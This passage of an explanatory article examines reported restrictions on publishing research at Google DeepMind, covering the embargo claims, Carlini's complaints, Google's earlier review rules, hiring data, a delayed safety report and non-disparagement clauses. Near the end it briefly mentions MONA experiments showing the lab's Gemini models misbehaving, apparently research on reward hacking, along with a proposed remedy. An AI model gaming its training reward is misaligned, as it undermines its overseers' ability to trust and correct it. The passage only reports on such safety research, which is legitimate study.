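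The embargo applied to papers the lab considered strategic. Investing.com and Márquez describe a six-month period, while ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says management holds papers for up to six months. That would be a short wait at many academic journals, but it is a long one in generative AI, where competitors may release a better model in the meantime.

The claims about blocked papers are the most serious and have the vaguest sourcing. Blocking a paper that shows Gemini doing badly protects a product, but with a paper about flaws in a competitor's model, ITdaily reports that the worry was about seeming hostile. If both claims are right, reviewers cared about how a paper would look as well as what it would reveal.

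The seven researchers in these accounts are unnamed, and former employees may have grievances. But Carlini (2025) had made a similar complaint under his own name a month earlier. In *Career Update*, he announced on 5 March that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, a rival AI company. Carlini studies attacks on machine learning systems and had joined Google Brain in 2018. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules. He blamed the lab's leaders, praised his immediate managers and kept the details of his complaints private. His post supports the general claim about stricter approval, but not the claims about particular blocked papers.

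### Google DeepMind's reply

The lab said it remained committed to publishing research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the lab said it was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. According to Investing.com's summary, the lab also spoke of balancing research against strategic and competitive interests.

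A personal blog, joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, summarises three further points from the lab's side:

1. Researchers would find out earlier what they could publish.
2. The lab still published hundreds of papers a year.
3. It published work on security flaws under a policy of responsible disclosure, which means giving the owner of a system time to fix a flaw before making it public.

The first point describes a real benefit to anyone who might otherwise spend months on a paper that will never come out, but it also implies that such papers exist. The second is easy to believe, since the lab announced more than 250 papers at three conferences in 2024. It doesn't refute the complaint, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still block the few that would embarrass it. The third conflicts with the claim about OpenAI's models only if the lab applied its disclosure policy every time.

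### Earlier rules at Google

Google had been tightening its review of papers for years. In December 2020, Reuters reported that the company had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", apparently that June (carried by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'*, 2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as facial analysis, or categorising people by race or politics. Other sensitive topics included China, the oil industry, religion and bias in Google's own services. The new review was in addition to the standard one, which checked papers for trade secrets.

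Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light:

- A senior manager told researchers studying content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft warned that the technology could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version said that it could promote accurate information and fairness, and the authors removed all references to Google products.
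- Authors of a paper on understanding a foreign language softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate, according to one source.
- Researchers had found that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, they published the finding but removed a discussion of the legal risks.

These cases came to light just after Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then a senior vice-president, replied to the wider criticism by saying Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. He also said the company was improving its review process because too many checks could become cumbersome.

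The 2020 story was about Google's own researchers, including those in Brain. DeepMind was still a separate operation, so the story isn't evidence of how DeepMind reviewed papers at the time.

In May 2023, weeks after the merger, The Washington Post reported that Google would now release AI papers only after it had had the chance to use their findings in products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. The company was also turning research into products faster. The embargo reported two years later looks like a more formal version of this policy, with a fixed waiting time.

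### The case for holding papers back

The main argument for tighter rules is about competition, and the transformer is the standard example. Eight researchers described this neural network design in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Google used it to improve its search engine, but OpenAI also built its GPT models on it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Márquez writes, Google declared a "code red" and reorganised to catch up. A company that funds expensive research and then gives competitors the results may struggle to justify the next project to its shareholders.

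The reported six-month embargo would have made little difference if applied to the transformer paper, because ChatGPT came out more than five years after it. To benefit from the design, Google would have had to keep it secret for years or build products with it faster. An embargo makes more sense for smaller improvements, such as a cheaper training method, where a few months' lead could matter a lot.

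Security is another reason for caution, since attackers can learn from papers on defences, as Delaney and colleagues note, and from papers on unfixed flaws. This is a reason to delay a paper while engineers work on a fix, but not to hold one back because it makes Gemini look worse than a competitor.

Even Carlini accepts some secrecy. He says he shares Anthropic's approach, which is to keep quiet about how to train the best models but publish research on safety and security. The reasoning is that safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage, because everyone needs it and nobody yet knows how to achieve it. On this view, the problem with Google DeepMind's rules would be that they restricted safety and security research.

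It is hard to tell whether the tighter rules helped the lab compete. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google had recently lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Three of the lab's engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. Secrecy did not keep the lab in front, but it might have been further behind if it had published more.

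### The case against

Carlini's main objection is that security research needs to be open by default, because no single organisation can find and fix every flaw in systems like these, so researchers have to learn from each other. He also objects to how review changes the papers that get through. He argues that scientific papers shouldn't read like press releases or legal documents.

Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru, raised a related concern in 2020. She told Reuters that if the company stops experts from publishing research on a suitable subject for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, that becomes a serious problem of censorship. This objection is strongest when the research is about the company's own product, because outsiders can't easily replace blocked research. They can test Gemini by using it, but they can't see its training data or internal activity.

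Others worry that less sharing will slow science. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the restrictions marked the end of an era of openness. She doubted that the lab would now release something like AlphaFold so readily. Her doubt may be too pessimistic, because the reported embargo was for generative AI papers and AlphaFold predicts protein structures. Her broader point still applies to research on language models, where the lab has most to lose by sharing. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* similarly observed that companies across the industry now withhold research they might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas.

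The rules may also make it harder to hire and keep researchers, whose careers depend on published work. One of the FT's anonymous sources called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some researchers left because of the restrictions.

Hiring data gives this argument some support. In 2022–23, Google DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI staff. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%. Worldwide, the lab hired about 12 people in these roles for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. The company's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

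The timing is weak evidence of cause. Current and former staff also told Nolan about large pay offers from rivals, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. A quarter of those who had left in the past year went to Anthropic, the most common destination, yet according to Carlini it doesn't publish its work on training models either. Researchers may mind secrecy less when the pay is better, or when the company still lets them publish the kind of work they care about.

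### The Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report

A separate dispute in 2025 concerned safety test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but didn't publish the model's safety report until weeks later. Fortune reported that British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay.

Both disputes are about how much the lab tells the public, but the obligations differ. The lab may choose whether to share a research paper, but a delayed safety report leaves people without information about the risks of a product they are already using. The publications list doesn't help in following the second dispute because it omits the technical reports on Gemini.

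### Changes in 2026

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that most of the original AlphaFold authors had moved to other work within the past year. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper had received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Google confirmed that the researchers had moved to projects on Gemini, enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Others had joined Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

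Almost a quarter of the lab's full-time authors on the original AlphaFold papers had left the company altogether. Zeki gives a higher figure, 13 of the 29 authors named on the AlphaFold 2 paper. The two counts cover different groups, and Zeki may also have counted people who moved to Isomorphic as having left.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the lab's science team, told the FT that its strategy had "evolved". For nine years it had focused on individual grand challenges, and it was now also building Gemini-based systems to help scientists and perhaps, one day, to automate parts of their work. This was a decision about staff with no direct connection to the publication rules, but it could affect what the lab publishes, because a researcher who moves from proteins to Gemini enters the area where the reported embargo applies.

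The following month, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations. Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of the lab and into its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. If members of that team wrote some of the ethics and society papers on the list, the list may gain fewer new ones even if the team writes as much as before.

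In November, The Washington Post reported that many of the lab's staff had signed contracts that barred them from criticising the company, even after leaving. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Google said that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and didn't plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google had begun to remove the clause from new contracts but hadn't changed the old ones.

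Together, the clause and the publication rules make it harder to find out what the lab holds back. A researcher whose paper never came out may also be afraid to complain in public, because the clause covers what people say about the company.

### Looking for the rules in the publications list

The list neither confirms nor refutes the FT's report. Its rate of new entries fell most sharply in May 2024, eleven months before the story appeared. Tighter rules could still have caused the drop, since Carlini describes approval getting harder over several years and ITdaily traces the change to the 2023 merger. But the page doesn't show whether the cause was stricter review or a failure to list papers.

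A blocked paper does not appear on the list. An embargoed paper eventually comes out and may be listed, but readers can't tell from the list whether it was held back or took six months longer to write.

The subjects of the entries are only slightly more helpful. The list has few capabilities papers, which could be due to commercial secrecy or to patchy listing. It also includes research that shows the lab's models misbehaving, such as MONA's experiments with Gemini. The rules evidently don't stop all such work, though MONA came out before the FT's report and presented a remedy along with the problem. A better test would be whether the list includes a paper that only reports that Gemini is less safe than a competitor's model.
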